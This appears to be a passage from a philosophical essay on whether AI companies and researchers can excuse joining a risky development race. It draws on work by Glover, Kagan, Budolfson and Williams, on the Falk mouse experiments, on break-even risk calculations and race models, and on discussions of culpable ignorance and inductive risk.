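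People who sincerely regret racing and blame the competition for it should want a rule that would stop anyone from taking their place. A company that lobbies against every such rule helps keep its own excuse true. It may reasonably object to a badly drafted law, but should be able to describe one it would accept.

### Whether an act that makes no difference can be wrong

Glover, who judges acts by their consequences, accepts that the excuse could succeed if an equally capable person would immediately take the job instead and no agreement is possible. He thinks people overestimate how often it does, partly because they confuse having a small effect with having none.

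In Glover's best-known example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a bowl of a hundred beans. Each bandit takes one villager's bowl and has plainly robbed somebody of lunch. The next week the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes one bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, but the bowls end up just as empty as before. Glover concludes that each bandit has done one lunch's worth of harm, a hundredth of the total. He calls this the principle of divisibility.

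The principle is a good answer to a participant who says their contribution is too small to matter, but not to the weapons scientist who says someone else would do the work. If one bandit stays at home and another takes his place, the villagers still lose all their beans.

To answer the scientist, Glover looks at the other effects of taking the job. A scientist who refuses can look for more useful research, while a rival applicant who cares less about the social value of research probably wouldn't. Refusing on principle may also influence colleagues, and it leaves the scientist free to campaign against chemical weapons without looking like a hypocrite. Some people might take the job to hold the project back by working slowly, but Glover warns that such constant deception may spread to the rest of a person's life.

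Glover concedes that these effects won't always be enough. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might be justified in accepting the job. But a refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could make a great difference. The excuse is therefore weaker for Hinton or a chief executive than for an unknown engineer, even if a company could replace all of them equally fast. One well-publicized departure might also set off what Glover calls a spiral, where the number of people doing something affects how many others join them.

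The philosopher Shelly Kagan argues that people who seem to make no difference should also count their small chance of having a large effect. *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (Budolfson, 2018) quotes his example of someone buying a factory-farmed chicken. The shop orders *T* more chickens after every *T* sales, rather than one after each sale. A shopper who doesn't know how many have sold has a 1 in *T* chance of triggering an order, so the expected effect of the purchase is (1/*T*) × *T*, or one chicken.

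Participants can apply the same reasoning to the claim that someone else would do the work. Suppose there is only a 1% chance that nobody would replace a participant who refuses, and that the risk of catastrophe would then fall by 2 percentage points. On average, refusing lowers the risk by 0.02 percentage points, which prevents 200 expected deaths if the catastrophe would kill a million people.

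Budolfson objects that the chance can be far below 1 in *T* when we know roughly where the threshold is. He imagines that Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. By Kagan's reasoning, each customer has a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing him to print 5,000 more, which comes to one extra shirt per customer. But since sales never come close to 18,000, buying a shirt has practically no effect.

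A long queue of applicants is like Richard's spare shirts. If one engineer declines a post at a company with hundreds of suitable candidates, someone else will almost certainly fill it, so Budolfson's objection applies to the engineer. It doesn't apply to a company with only two serious rivals, whose withdrawal would leave a gap that few others could fill.

*When is inefficacy objectionable*, a 2020 reply to arguments of this kind, points out that the strongest of them apply to groups as well as to individuals. A few hundred extra customers would have no more effect on Richard's printing than one would, so what each should do doesn't conflict with what they should do together. The reply therefore offers little comfort to racing companies, because all three would cut the risk by 18 points if they paced together, however little one of them could achieve alone.

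Even Budolfson accepts that someone who joins a group assault violates the victim's rights, whether or not joining changes the outcome. If people have a right not to face an unfair risk, as Hansson proposed, a company may wrong them by imposing one even if another company would have done the same.

Glover discusses a related idea from Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said that a brave person refuses to take part in lies, even if lies come to rule the world. Glover admires people who live this way but suspects that others may suffer so that they can avoid doing wrong themselves. He has in mind a case invented by Bernard Williams, in which soldiers are about to shoot twenty prisoners and offer to free nineteen if a visitor shoots one. If the visitor refuses in order to keep his integrity, nineteen prisoners die who would have been freed.

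That objection has little force against someone who refuses to join a race because they think it is wrong. If a replacement would do the same harm, refusing leaves the public no worse off. The replacement excuse may show that taking the job is permissible, but it gives no reason to take it. The participant must have other reasons, such as the salary or the interest of the work.

**Helping without making a difference.** Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, rejects the assumption that an act can help only if it makes a difference. Nefsky describes a voter who sees her vote as real progress towards a Clinton victory, without supposing that it will decide the election. Roughly, Nefsky holds that an act can help bring about a result if the result might otherwise not happen, partly because too few people act that way. Clinton might lose for lack of votes, so each vote for her can help.

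The same seems true of harm. If a catastrophe might not happen unless enough companies race, each company that races can help cause it. The weapons scientist is a harder case. If there are so many applicants that the project could never fail for lack of scientists, taking the job may not help the project in Nefsky's sense. But if enough refusals might stop the project, each scientist who accepts helps it go ahead.

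### How people behave when the excuse is available

Falk and colleagues tested whether people are more willing to do harm when others may do it anyway. In their main experiment, 252 people, mostly university students, chose between saving a mouse and taking €10 to have it gassed, after watching a video of the procedure. Of the 124 who decided alone, 46.0% took the money.

The other 128 decided in groups of eight, at the same time and without knowing what the others chose. If anyone in a group took the €10, all eight of its mice died. This time 58.6% took the money, and every group lost its mice. The difference between the two percentages was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.04). But eight mice were at stake instead of one, which should have made people more reluctant. The researchers estimated that only 8.9% of people deciding alone would have taken €10 to kill eight mice.

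People who thought someone else in their group would take the money were more likely to take it themselves. Still, 17.9% of those who saw no chance that their choice would matter refused the money. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would all have died without the experiment, though participants learned this only afterwards.

A second experiment, with 481 people, used donations to a charity for children with cancer. Of those who decided alone, 39.7% kept €10 instead of giving the charity €15. In groups of eight, where one selfish choice cancelled a donation of €120, 58.3% kept the money. When these groups repeated the experiment, the figure rose by 12.5 percentage points. In other groups, people chose in turn, knowing the earlier choices, and 72.1% kept the money. Once somebody had cancelled the donation, nearly everyone after them kept the money too.

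These people don't seem to have fooled themselves into feeling powerless. In the groups that decided all at once, they overestimated the chance that their own choice would determine the outcome, and 87 uninvolved observers made much the same mistake.

However, nobody in these groups took anyone else's place. Bartling and Özdemir (2023), in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, studied a situation closer to the replacement excuse, in which a competitor may close a profitable deal that someone else turns down for ethical reasons. A 2017 version of the paper reported that people didn't use the excuse when a social norm classed the selfish act as immoral. Without such a norm, they were more inclined to act selfishly if another person could otherwise do so. The 2023 article says only that the data are consistent with the possibility that a clear norm limits the excuse. If norms do have this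 effect, AI developers are largely free to use the excuse, because people still disagree about whether building more powerful AI is wrong.

No percentage can settle whether the excuse is sound. In the charity groups that decided at the same time, at least two people always kept the money, so nobody could have saved the donation alone. People who judge acts by their results may think this excuses everyone in the group, while others will think each person had a duty not to take part. Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who hid Enron's losses, said the company would have found someone else if he had refused, "but that doesn't excuse it".

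The mouse experiment does suggest that people who act on the excuse can leave themselves worse off. From participants' choices, Falk and colleagues estimated that the death of eight mice was as bad for the average participant as losing about €71. More than half received €10 in return. On average, participants ended up the equivalent of about €65 worse off than if everyone had refused. Executives who sincerely fear a catastrophe, but race because others will, may also end up worse off by their own values than if everyone had refused to race.

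### When the excuse reduces blame

Blame depends on what a participant had good reason to believe at the time. Someone who checked carefully and wrongly concluded that a replacement was ready may deserve less blame than someone who never checked and happened to be right. The excuse is strongest when the participant had good evidence for all of the following:

- Someone would have stepped in because the participant refused, and would have done about as much harm.
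- The replacement would have come so soon, or so early in the technology's development, that the delay was worth little.
- Refusing publicly would not have led others to refuse or helped to bring about a joint agreement.
- The work did not violate anyone's rights, whatever its results.

A participant who only partly meets these conditions should be only partly excused. If someone else would have done the same work four months later, the excuse covers what would have happened anyway, but the participant is still responsible for making it happen four months sooner. Even a participant who is fully excused for doing the work is not excused for opposing a rule that would have stopped everyone from doing it.

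A junior engineer in a crowded job market may meet all four conditions. The head of one of three leading companies would struggle to meet even the first, since few organizations could take the company's place. The third would be harder still, since rivals and governments would notice if the company stopped.

Hinton consoles himself with the excuse that someone else would have done his work, but he has a better defence. He told TMTPost that he wasn't very aware of the risks when he was helping to develop AI, and that with the same knowledge he would do the same again. If his ignorance was reasonable, it would excuse him even if nobody could have replaced him. The executives who signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk can't plead ignorance about their work since then, so their defence depends on whether the claims about who would replace them are true.

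## Testing the claim that a careful participant makes the race safer

Founders of AI companies tend to argue that a replacement would do the work worse, rather than just as well. In an email of 25 May 2015, reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Sam Altman told Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Musk had a personal reason to distrust Google. According to Fortune (2026), he testified in court that its co-founder Larry Page had once called him a "specieist", apparently for putting humans ahead of machines.

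Altman, Musk and others launched OpenAI in December 2015 as a non-profit. In its opening announcement, OpenAI (2015) wrote that the field would need a leading institution able to "prioritize a good outcome for all over its own self-interest".

Amodei worked at OpenAI until he and several colleagues left to start Anthropic, which makes a similar argument. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave in *Claude's Constitution*. They admit that the company is in a "peculiar position", because it thinks AI may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history and builds it anyway. They call this a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused companies at the frontier than developers who care less about safety. They also argue that commercial success pays for research on the most advanced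 models and gives Anthropic more influence over policy and industry norms.

By November 2026, Amodei was putting less weight on which company builds advanced AI first. His "Race to the Top" means setting an example that competitors have commercial reasons to follow, rather than hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Anthropic publishes safety techniques that other companies can adopt, and its practices attract researchers whom those companies also want. When recruits accept a job because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice. But he admits to "a real tension", because a leading company can do more to improve its competitors' practices, but being ahead also accelerates the field.

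The strongest form of the safer-participant argument has three premises: rivals will build the technology with or without the careful company, the company takes more care than whoever it displaces, and its example improves rivals' conduct more than its competition worsens it. If all three are true, staying out leaves everyone in more danger, even if the company would not have won the race.

### The break-even calculation

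Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 20% without the careful company. If the company joins, it has a 30% chance of building the decisive system, the one that determines the outcome, and its system carries a 10% risk. The total risk would fall to 17% if the rivals stayed as careful as before, but a new competitor gives them a reason to hurry.

| Risk if a rival builds the decisive system | From the careful company | From rivals | Total risk |
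|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.3 × 10% = 3% | 0.7 × 20% = 14% | 17% |
| 24% | 3% | 0.7 × 24% = 16.8% | 19.8% |
| 25% | 3% | 0.7 × 25% = 17.5% | 20.5% |

In the last row, the company has made the world more dangerous, even though its own system is half as risky as the ones it competed with. It would break even if it raised its rivals' risk by about 4.3 percentage points. In general, if the company has a probability *p* of building the decisive system, its own risk is *a*, and the risk without it is *R*, the break-even increase in its rivals' risk is *p*(*R* − *a*)/(1 − *p*).

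That allowance shrinks to 1.1 points for a small company with a 10% chance of building the decisive system. With a 50% chance it is 10 points, so a careful company has a strong motive to become a leader, but leading also speeds up everyone else. The allowance also depends on how careful the company is. If its own risk is 15% instead of 10%, the allowance falls from 4.3 points to 2.1.

Amodei's version of the argument is better than Altman's because it can work even if the careful company doesn't win the race. If the company's example lowered its rivals' risk from 20% to 18%, the company would help even if it had no chance of building the decisive system. But the net effect matters, because competition can also raise the rivals' risk. If the example lowers that risk by 3 points and competition raises it by 5, the rivals' risk rises by 2 points and the total risk is 18.4%.

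Nobody can estimate these effects to within a point, yet a one-point change in the table is enough to switch the company from helping to harming. An executive who relies on the argument should therefore be able to show that the estimated benefit exceeds the estimated harm by clearly more than the likely error.

The effect also depends on whom the careful company displaces. Suppose the original 20% came from two rivals with equal chances of building the decisive system, one with a 10% risk and the other with a 30% risk. If neither rival changes its conduct, the total falls to 14% when the newcomer takes its 30% chance of building the system entirely from the reckless rival, but stays at 20% when it takes that chance entirely from the careful one. The second case is a real worry because a company with a reputation for safety will tend to hire safety-minded people, many of whom would otherwise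 be a moderating influence elsewhere. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, which may have become less careful without them.

### What an extra team does in the precipice model

The model by Armstrong and colleagues gives a reason to expect rivals to take more risks when a new team joins. When no team knows anyone's capability, a shortcut on safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But with *n* teams, the shortcut adds to the danger only in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. As more teams join, the same shortcut therefore adds less danger, and each team has less reason to avoid it.

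The paper also works out what happens when teams know more. If each team knows only its own capability, *x*, it chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), capped at 1 (full safety), where *e* is enmity. Weaker teams therefore take more risk. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*, also capped at 1. This table gives the chance of disaster with full enmity and with *μ*, the top of the capability range, set at 1.

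| What each team knows | Two teams | Three teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 67% |
| Only its own | 67% | 75% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 75% |

An extra team raises the chance of disaster in every row. It can lower the chance when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. With *μ* = 10, the chance of disaster is 1.3% with two teams and 0.7% with three. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

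However, no team in the model is a careful participant. All teams have the same enmity, payoffs and rule for choosing safety, so the newcomer is as willing to cut corners as everyone else. The paper doesn't include a team that takes full precautions whatever the others do, but its method extends to that case. If such a team joins two ordinary rivals, with *μ* = 1, full enmity and no information about capability, each rival's safety level satisfies *s*³ + 6*s* = 3, which gives about 0.48 instead of 0.5. The careful team wins only 3.7% of the time because its precautions lower its score so much. The total risk falls from 50% to 49.9%.

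So the careful team does far less harm than an ordinary third team, which would raise the risk to 67%, but it also does almost no good. The break-even example assumed the company's 30% chance of winning and its 10% risk separately, but a company can't freely choose both when precautions slow it down.

The model leaves out several factors that might help the careful company's case. Teams can't negotiate or copy one another's safety techniques, and no government oversees them. The model also assumes that each unit of safety reduces progress by one unit, although some safety work may improve a product. Other omissions might weaken the company's case, such as new teams starting in response to existing ones.

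The model also assumes a single finish line. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, points out that AI companies may instead compete indefinitely to stay ahead. In such a race, a leader with a larger lead has less reason to trade safety for speed. A careful newcomer that catches up shrinks that lead and so gives the leader more reason to make that trade.

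Askell and colleagues regard responsible development as a collective action problem in which companies may all prefer more safety but be unwilling to act alone. Cooperation is more likely when developers trust each other and when a company doesn't lose much if others fail to match its restraint. A careful company could help with both, for instance by showing that a safety measure is less of a burden than its rivals feared. But if its founders started it because they didn't trust the existing companies, trust is low from the start.

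### Evidence that safety practices spread

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes how it will assess and limit catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic later said it had hoped other companies would introduce similar policies. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic's policy was the first framework of its kind, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. These frameworks have also been a basis for regulation, including in California.

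This is good evidence that a practice can spread, but it is harder to say how much of the spread Anthropic caused. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments persuaded 16 companies to promise safety frameworks, and some would probably have written one without Anthropic's example. But governments can more easily ask companies for something that a competitor has already done. Twelve companies could also publish frameworks without lowering the risk at all if none of them delayed a model because of one.

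The mechanism in Amodei's story about recruits is believable, because companies compete hard for a small number of researchers. He says it works "almost without fail" but gives no figures and doesn't name the practices. It probably works best for practices that recruits can see and care about, and less well for a decision to spend three more months on tests that nobody outside the company will hear about.

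Relaxed standards can spread in the same way. Anthropic loosened its policy in February 2026, and PC Gamer reported that Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, noted in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always reserved the right to drop key commitments that other developers weren't matching. GovAI thought it better to be honest about constraints than to retain promises nobody would follow, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments.

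The revised policy defends staying in the race on the grounds that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" if a careful company paused alone. That may be true, but if the careful company must keep up with those developers to have any influence, those developers already limit how careful it can be. Its 10% risk in the break-even example would then rise with its rivals' risk.

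### Evidence that new entrants speed up the race

Altman wanted an alternative to Google, and Amodei's group then left OpenAI and built another, Anthropic. Musk also left OpenAI, and he founded xAI in 2023. Altman testified in 2026 that Musk had been "trying to beat us down as he started a competitor", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Someone deciding in 2015 whether OpenAI would make the race safer should ideally have counted the companies its members would later create.

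Rivals also react to products. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, about ten weeks later. Google had been developing such models for years but was slow to release them, so ChatGPT very likely hastened Bard's release. It is less clear how much ChatGPT hastened the underlying research, which matters most for catastrophic risk.

AI was probably going to attract competitors eventually once it became profitable, as defenders of the newcomers can argue. But this is the replacement excuse again, and a few years' difference could matter a lot. Amodei himself concedes the acceleration. He thinks that Anthropic's record "validates the overall strategy" and says that the company has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its lead. Such sacrifices are evidence that Anthropic is sincere, and perhaps that its own systems are safer, but they are little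 help in judging whether its rivals took more risks because it existed.

Altman, Musk and Amodei each helped start a company partly because they distrusted the people already in the race. They can't all have been the safest, though each could have been safer than the average of those they displaced. OpenAI's history is a warning, because in 2015 it described itself as free from any need to make money, and it now competes for customers and investors like everyone else. When founders estimate how careful their company will be, they are partly predicting what its managers will do under pressure they haven't yet felt.

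The public evidence doesn't establish whether the net effect is positive or negative.

### Three arguments against joining, and the replies

In *Against racing to AGI*, which is about states rather than companies, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that rushing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) first is in nobody's interest. AGI is AI that matches the most competent humans in every cognitive field. One of their reasons is that careful engineering addresses only some of the dangers. A well-designed AGI might not seize power, but its owner could misuse it, or a frightened rival could start a war to prevent its completion. People might also gradually hand over power to AI until they could no longer take it back. If they are right, the careful company's 10% is probably too low, since much of the risk doesn't depend on who builds the system.

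They add that safety tests are of little use to a developer who can't stop when the results are bad. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers also have half as long to work with each generation of models before the next replaces it.

After allowing for these dangers, and for doubts about whether the winner could really dominate the loser, they give one side's payoffs as follows.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
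|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 1 |

The paper concludes that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But in this table racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races, so the case for restraint depends on influencing the rival. If the rival has a 90% chance of racing against someone who races, racing is worth 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2. Holding back is worth more only if it brings the rival's chance of racing below 60%. The paper states that its numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes, so the 60% is just an illustration. It does argue that restraint makes rivals substantially less likely to race, and that agreements and deterrence can reduce the chance further.

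A careful company's best reply is that it has less influence than a superpower. China would notice and might respond if the United States held back, but if one of five companies withdrew, the other four might take its customers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do if a rival is certain to race. The company could also say that it isn't racing in their sense because its main aim isn't to be first, but this reply is convincing only to the extent that the company is willing to fall behind.

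*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, published in October 2026, argues that in a race with China, the United States could lose, provoke a war, or lose control of the AI. It responds to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who argued in 2024 that a country with a healthy lead could "cash in" part of it to do extra safety work. This helps only if the country is willing to give up some of its lead, and according to the paper, the Trump administration probably would not be. A company's investors may also be reluctant to give up a lead they have paid for.

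The same paper also gives some support to the idea of a race to the top. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because neither side wanted the other to lose control of its warheads. Since no state gains from a rival losing control of its AI, good safety techniques should spread in the same way, even from a country that works on them alone.

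A careful company could point out that the Americans had their own warheads to fit the locks to, and that safety researchers likewise need advanced models to work on. But this supports access to such models rather than a lead in the race. Outside researchers with enough access could do some of the work without adding another competitor.

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety* that safety work itself may increase the danger. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk is a safety device, but it will only help her climb to a height from which the fall could kill her, so you shouldn't give it to her. They argue that AI is also certain to fail seriously at some point, and that the more powerful it is by then, the worse the result will be. Safety measures, on this argument, postpone the first failure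 until the AI is more powerful. Since we shouldn't do what we expect to make things worse, we shouldn't provide them.

Some safety research has also helped to advance the technology it was meant to make safer. In 2017 Amodei and others developed a way to train AI from human judgements of its behaviour, partly as a step towards safer systems. The method later helped make chatbots useful enough to sell to millions of people, which brought in the money for more powerful ones.

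The most promising reply is to deny that the fall is certain. If a low fall does 10 units of harm and a high fall does 50, chalk is a mistake for a climber who is bound to fall anyway, but a good idea if it cuts her chance of falling to less than 20%. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety measures depend on fallible people, that near-perfect safety gets ever harder to achieve, and that one brief lapse may be enough. These are good reasons to expect accidents, but they don't show that a catastrophic one is certain.

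Their focus on the first failure is also a problem, as one of their own examples shows. A terrorist plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city, and you can save only the village. Saving it makes the first attack larger, but you should obviously save it anyway. They also accept that attaching handles to the rock could be a great idea, because the climber can grab them as she falls. A careful company could therefore defend safety work that limits the damage from a failure more easily than work that mainly makes a stronger model fit for sale.

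### When the sum comes out in the company's favour

Even if the careful company lowers the total risk, it may still be wrong to join the race. In 1973 Bernard Williams described George, a chemist in poor health who has small children and can't find a job. An older colleague offers to get him one in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague says that if George refuses, the job will go to a chemist without his scruples, who will probably push the research harder.

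Glover's weapons scientist expected a replacement who would do the same work, whereas George's replacement would do more harm than he would. Someone who judges acts only by their results must tell George to take the job. Williams thought this answer was probably wrong and, even if right, not obviously so, though a utilitarian would have to call it obvious. This reasoning treats George as a means of producing good results, who must drop his deepest commitments whenever other people's plans mean that doing so would produce better results. Williams called this an attack on George's integrity.

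An AI safety researcher who thinks that nobody should build superintelligence is in George's position when a leading company offers them a job. Amodei is not, because he joined the field thinking AI would speed up medical research. Building it carefully is his own project, so integrity gives him little reason to refuse.

Another difference matters more for companies. George would do good mainly by being less zealous than his replacement, whereas a company that wants influence at the frontier has to be nearly as zealous as its rivals.

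Many people think it is worse to cause a harm than to fail to prevent an equal one. At the 24% figure in the break-even table, the company prevents 6 percentage points of risk, because it has a 30% chance of displacing a rival whose system would have carried a 20% risk. But it also creates 5.8 points of risk, 3 through its own system and 2.8 by making its rivals less careful. Anyone who thinks creating a risk is even 4% worse than failing to prevent an equal one should reject that exchange.

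The best reply is that the same people bear both risks. A surgeon who kills one patient and uses the organs to save five others sacrifices that patient, whereas here everyone's chance of dying falls slightly, so it is hard to say who has grounds for complaint.

A surgeon needs a patient's consent even for an operation that would lower the patient's risk. The public has not given such consent to a company that joins a technology race to make it safer, and the company has estimated the risk itself and will be paid for its work. The company could partly meet this objection by letting outsiders check its estimate and by supporting laws that let the public refuse.

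In 1973, Michael Walzer illustrated the problem of dirty hands with a politician who orders the torture of a rebel leader to find out where bombs are hidden around a city. Walzer thought that giving the order could be right and that the politician would still be guilty of a serious wrong. A good politician would know this and feel guilty. Critics find the idea confused. They argue that nobody can be guilty of doing what they ought to do, so the politician should feel regret instead.

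Whichever word is right, a company that calls its position a calculated bet still has obligations to the people it endangers, even if the calculation is favourable. It should acknowledge the danger it adds, accept liability for harm, and keep looking for a way to get the same benefit with less added risk. Voters also can't remove a chief executive as they can a politician with dirty hands.

### Degrees of complicity

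Chiara Lepora, a doctor who had worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin defend some of these compromises in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). One of their main cases is the aid effort in the refugee camps of eastern Zaire after the Rwandan genocide of 1994. Men who had led the killing controlled the camps and diverted aid to rebuild their forces. The doctors helped the killers by staying, but sick refugees would die if they left. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières withdrew that November, while other sections stayed into 1995.

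Lepora and Goodin argue that complicity comes in degrees. They consider it worse when the main wrong is worse, when the contribution is more important to that wrong, and when the helper acts more freely, knows more, or shares the wrongdoers' purpose. Complicity always counts against an act, but enough good can outweigh it, so the doctors who stayed may have been both complicit and justified.

By these criteria, a careful company that joins a reckless race is complicit to a considerable degree. It knows the danger, since it publishes warnings about it, and nobody forces it to compete. It shares its rivals' aim of building more powerful systems, though not their carelessness, and its contribution to the race grows as it approaches the front. How complicit it is also depends on its individual choices. Publishing a cheaper way to train large models, for example, helps rivals race much more than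 publishing a test for dangerous behaviour does.

The compromise could still be justified if the company greatly reduces the risk and couldn't do so in a less harmful way. The doctors had a strong case that they had no less harmful way to help, because they could treat the refugees only where the refugees were. An AI company has to explain why it couldn't do its safety research without selling frontier models. It also has more reason than the doctors did to distrust its own answer, because it makes money by staying in the race.

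## Finding what a participant had a duty to know and disclose

In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), William Clifford imagined a shipowner about to send a ship full of emigrants to sea. The ship was old and had often needed repairs, and people had warned him that it might not be seaworthy. An overhaul would have been expensive, so he talked himself out of his doubts. He reasoned that the ship had survived many storms and that Providence would surely protect so many families, and he decided that it was ungenerous to suspect the builders. By the time the ship sailed he had "a sincere and comfortable conviction" that it was safe, and when it sank he collected the insurance money.

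Clifford, a mathematician, held that the shipowner was guilty of those deaths even though he sincerely believed the ship was safe, because he had formed that belief by stifling his doubts and avoiding the inspection that might have confirmed them. Clifford thought the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had been sound and made many safe voyages, because he still would have had no right to his belief on the evidence he had.

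One might object that the owner was wrong only to let the ship sail, since he could have gone on believing it was safe and still ordered an inspection. Clifford agreed that he should have ordered one, but doubted that someone who strongly believes something, or wants to believe it, can investigate it fairly. That is a good reason to have somebody else inspect the ship.

An AI executive who publishes warnings about AI in general can still stifle doubts about their own company's latest model, as Clifford's shipowner did about his ship, because delaying it would be expensive. A run of harmless releases makes those doubts easier to stifle. In a passage that The Spectator quoted in January 1877, Clifford warned that a credulous society would "lose the habit of testing things", and a company could lose that habit too.

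### Ignorance that is someone's fault

In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), the philosopher Holly Smith discusses a doctor who gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyesight. A recent medical journal had warned of this danger, but the doctor hadn't read it. Smith calls the failure to read the journal the "benighting act" and the treatment the "unwitting wrongful act". The ignorance is culpable if the doctor was to blame for not reading the journal and harm of this kind was a known risk of not reading it. The doctor would have a good excuse if the warning had appeared only in a gardening magazine, because harm to patients isn't a known risk of not reading one.

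It is harder to say whether the doctor is to blame for the baby's injury or only for not reading the journal. Suppose two doctors skip the same issue, and only one ever treats a premature baby. If luck can't affect what people deserve, as Parfit held, the two are equally to blame.

If the doctor sincerely thought that the journal never contained anything useful, then to blame the doctor for not reading it, we would need to find an earlier fault that explains this belief, and perhaps another behind that. The philosopher Gideon Rosen argued that this search has to end with someone knowingly doing wrong, and that we can rarely be confident of finding such a moment. Clifford's shipowner is an easy case because he knew about his doubts. An executive who cancels a test after a colleague says it might go badly is nearly as easy.

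Others think people can be to blame for what they should have foreseen, even if they never thought of it. Trusilo and Danks point out that someone who throws a rock at a person's head can't escape responsibility by refusing to recognize what will probably happen. They contrast this with a hidden machine that kills a stranger if you take ten breaths in exactly 50.17 seconds. Nobody could reasonably foresee that, so you wouldn't be to blame. AI companies have published long lists of the dangers they expect, which makes their position more like the rock-thrower's.

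### How much evidence is enough

A participant can't investigate forever and has to decide when the evidence is good enough. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that this decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. We demand much stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

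Suppose releasing a dangerous system would cause a loss *L*, holding back a safe one would cause a loss *D*, and the system has a probability *p* of being dangerous. Releasing it has an expected loss of *pL*, and holding it back has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*D*. Releasing it is better only if *p* is below *D*/(*D* + *L*). If the two mistakes are equally bad, that limit is 50%. If wrongly releasing the system is 999 times worse, the limit is 0.1%. An engineer who calls a system "safe enough" has therefore made a moral judgement about how bad each mistake would be, perhaps without noticing.

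Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists could avoid such judgements by reporting probabilities and letting others decide what to do. But as Rudner had already argued, a scientist who reports a probability must first decide that there is enough evidence for that figure. This division of labour is also less clear in a company, where the people who estimate a risk may answer to those who want to release the product.

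The problem is now called inductive risk, and Heather Douglas showed in 2000 that it arises long before anyone states a conclusion. Pathologists disagreed about which slides of rat livers from a study of the toxic chemical dioxin showed cancer. Counting the doubtful slides as cancer risks a false alarm, while leaving them out risks missing a real danger. AI researchers face a similar choice when a model gives a false answer that could be either deception or a mistake. Douglas later argued that values can help researchers decide how much evidence to demand but are not evidence themselves, so a company can't treat the benefits of releasing a model as a reason to think the model is safe.

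*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it needs to be before we should take it seriously. Its example is the space shuttle Challenger. The night before the launch in January 1986, the engineer Roger Boisjoly and his colleagues warned that cold weather might stop the rubber seals on the rockets from working. Managers overruled them, and seven astronauts died. The engineers' warning deserved to be taken seriously even though they had no large trials to rely on. Warnings about AI disasters can also deserve this, even though nobody has objective probabilities for them.

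Another objection is that anyone could then block any project by imagining a big enough disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That is a fair defence of the public warnings, but it doesn't help with a company's claim that the risk from one model is very low, because it is hard to know whether to trust such a low estimate.

Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that a nuclear chain reaction wouldn't spread out of control, and whether they had ever asked themselves that question.

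### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

The physicists planning the atomic bomb did at least ask whether it could ignite the atmosphere. In the summer of 1942, Robert Oppenheimer met a group of them in Berkeley to discuss how to build one. Edward Teller suggested that a bomb might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse, releasing energy that could ignite more air until the whole atmosphere burned. Hans Bethe soon concluded this was impossible, but Oppenheimer still took the problem to Arthur Compton, a leader of the project. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Compton's later view that it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

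Bethe recalled in a 1991 interview that Teller gave the problem to Emil Konopinski at Los Alamos, and that Konopinski's work settled it. The best-known report on the question, LA-602, by Konopinski, C. Marvin and Teller, dates from 1946, so the decision to go ahead with the first bomb test, Trinity, in July 1945 must have relied on earlier work. Some popular accounts wrongly say they completed the report six months before the test.

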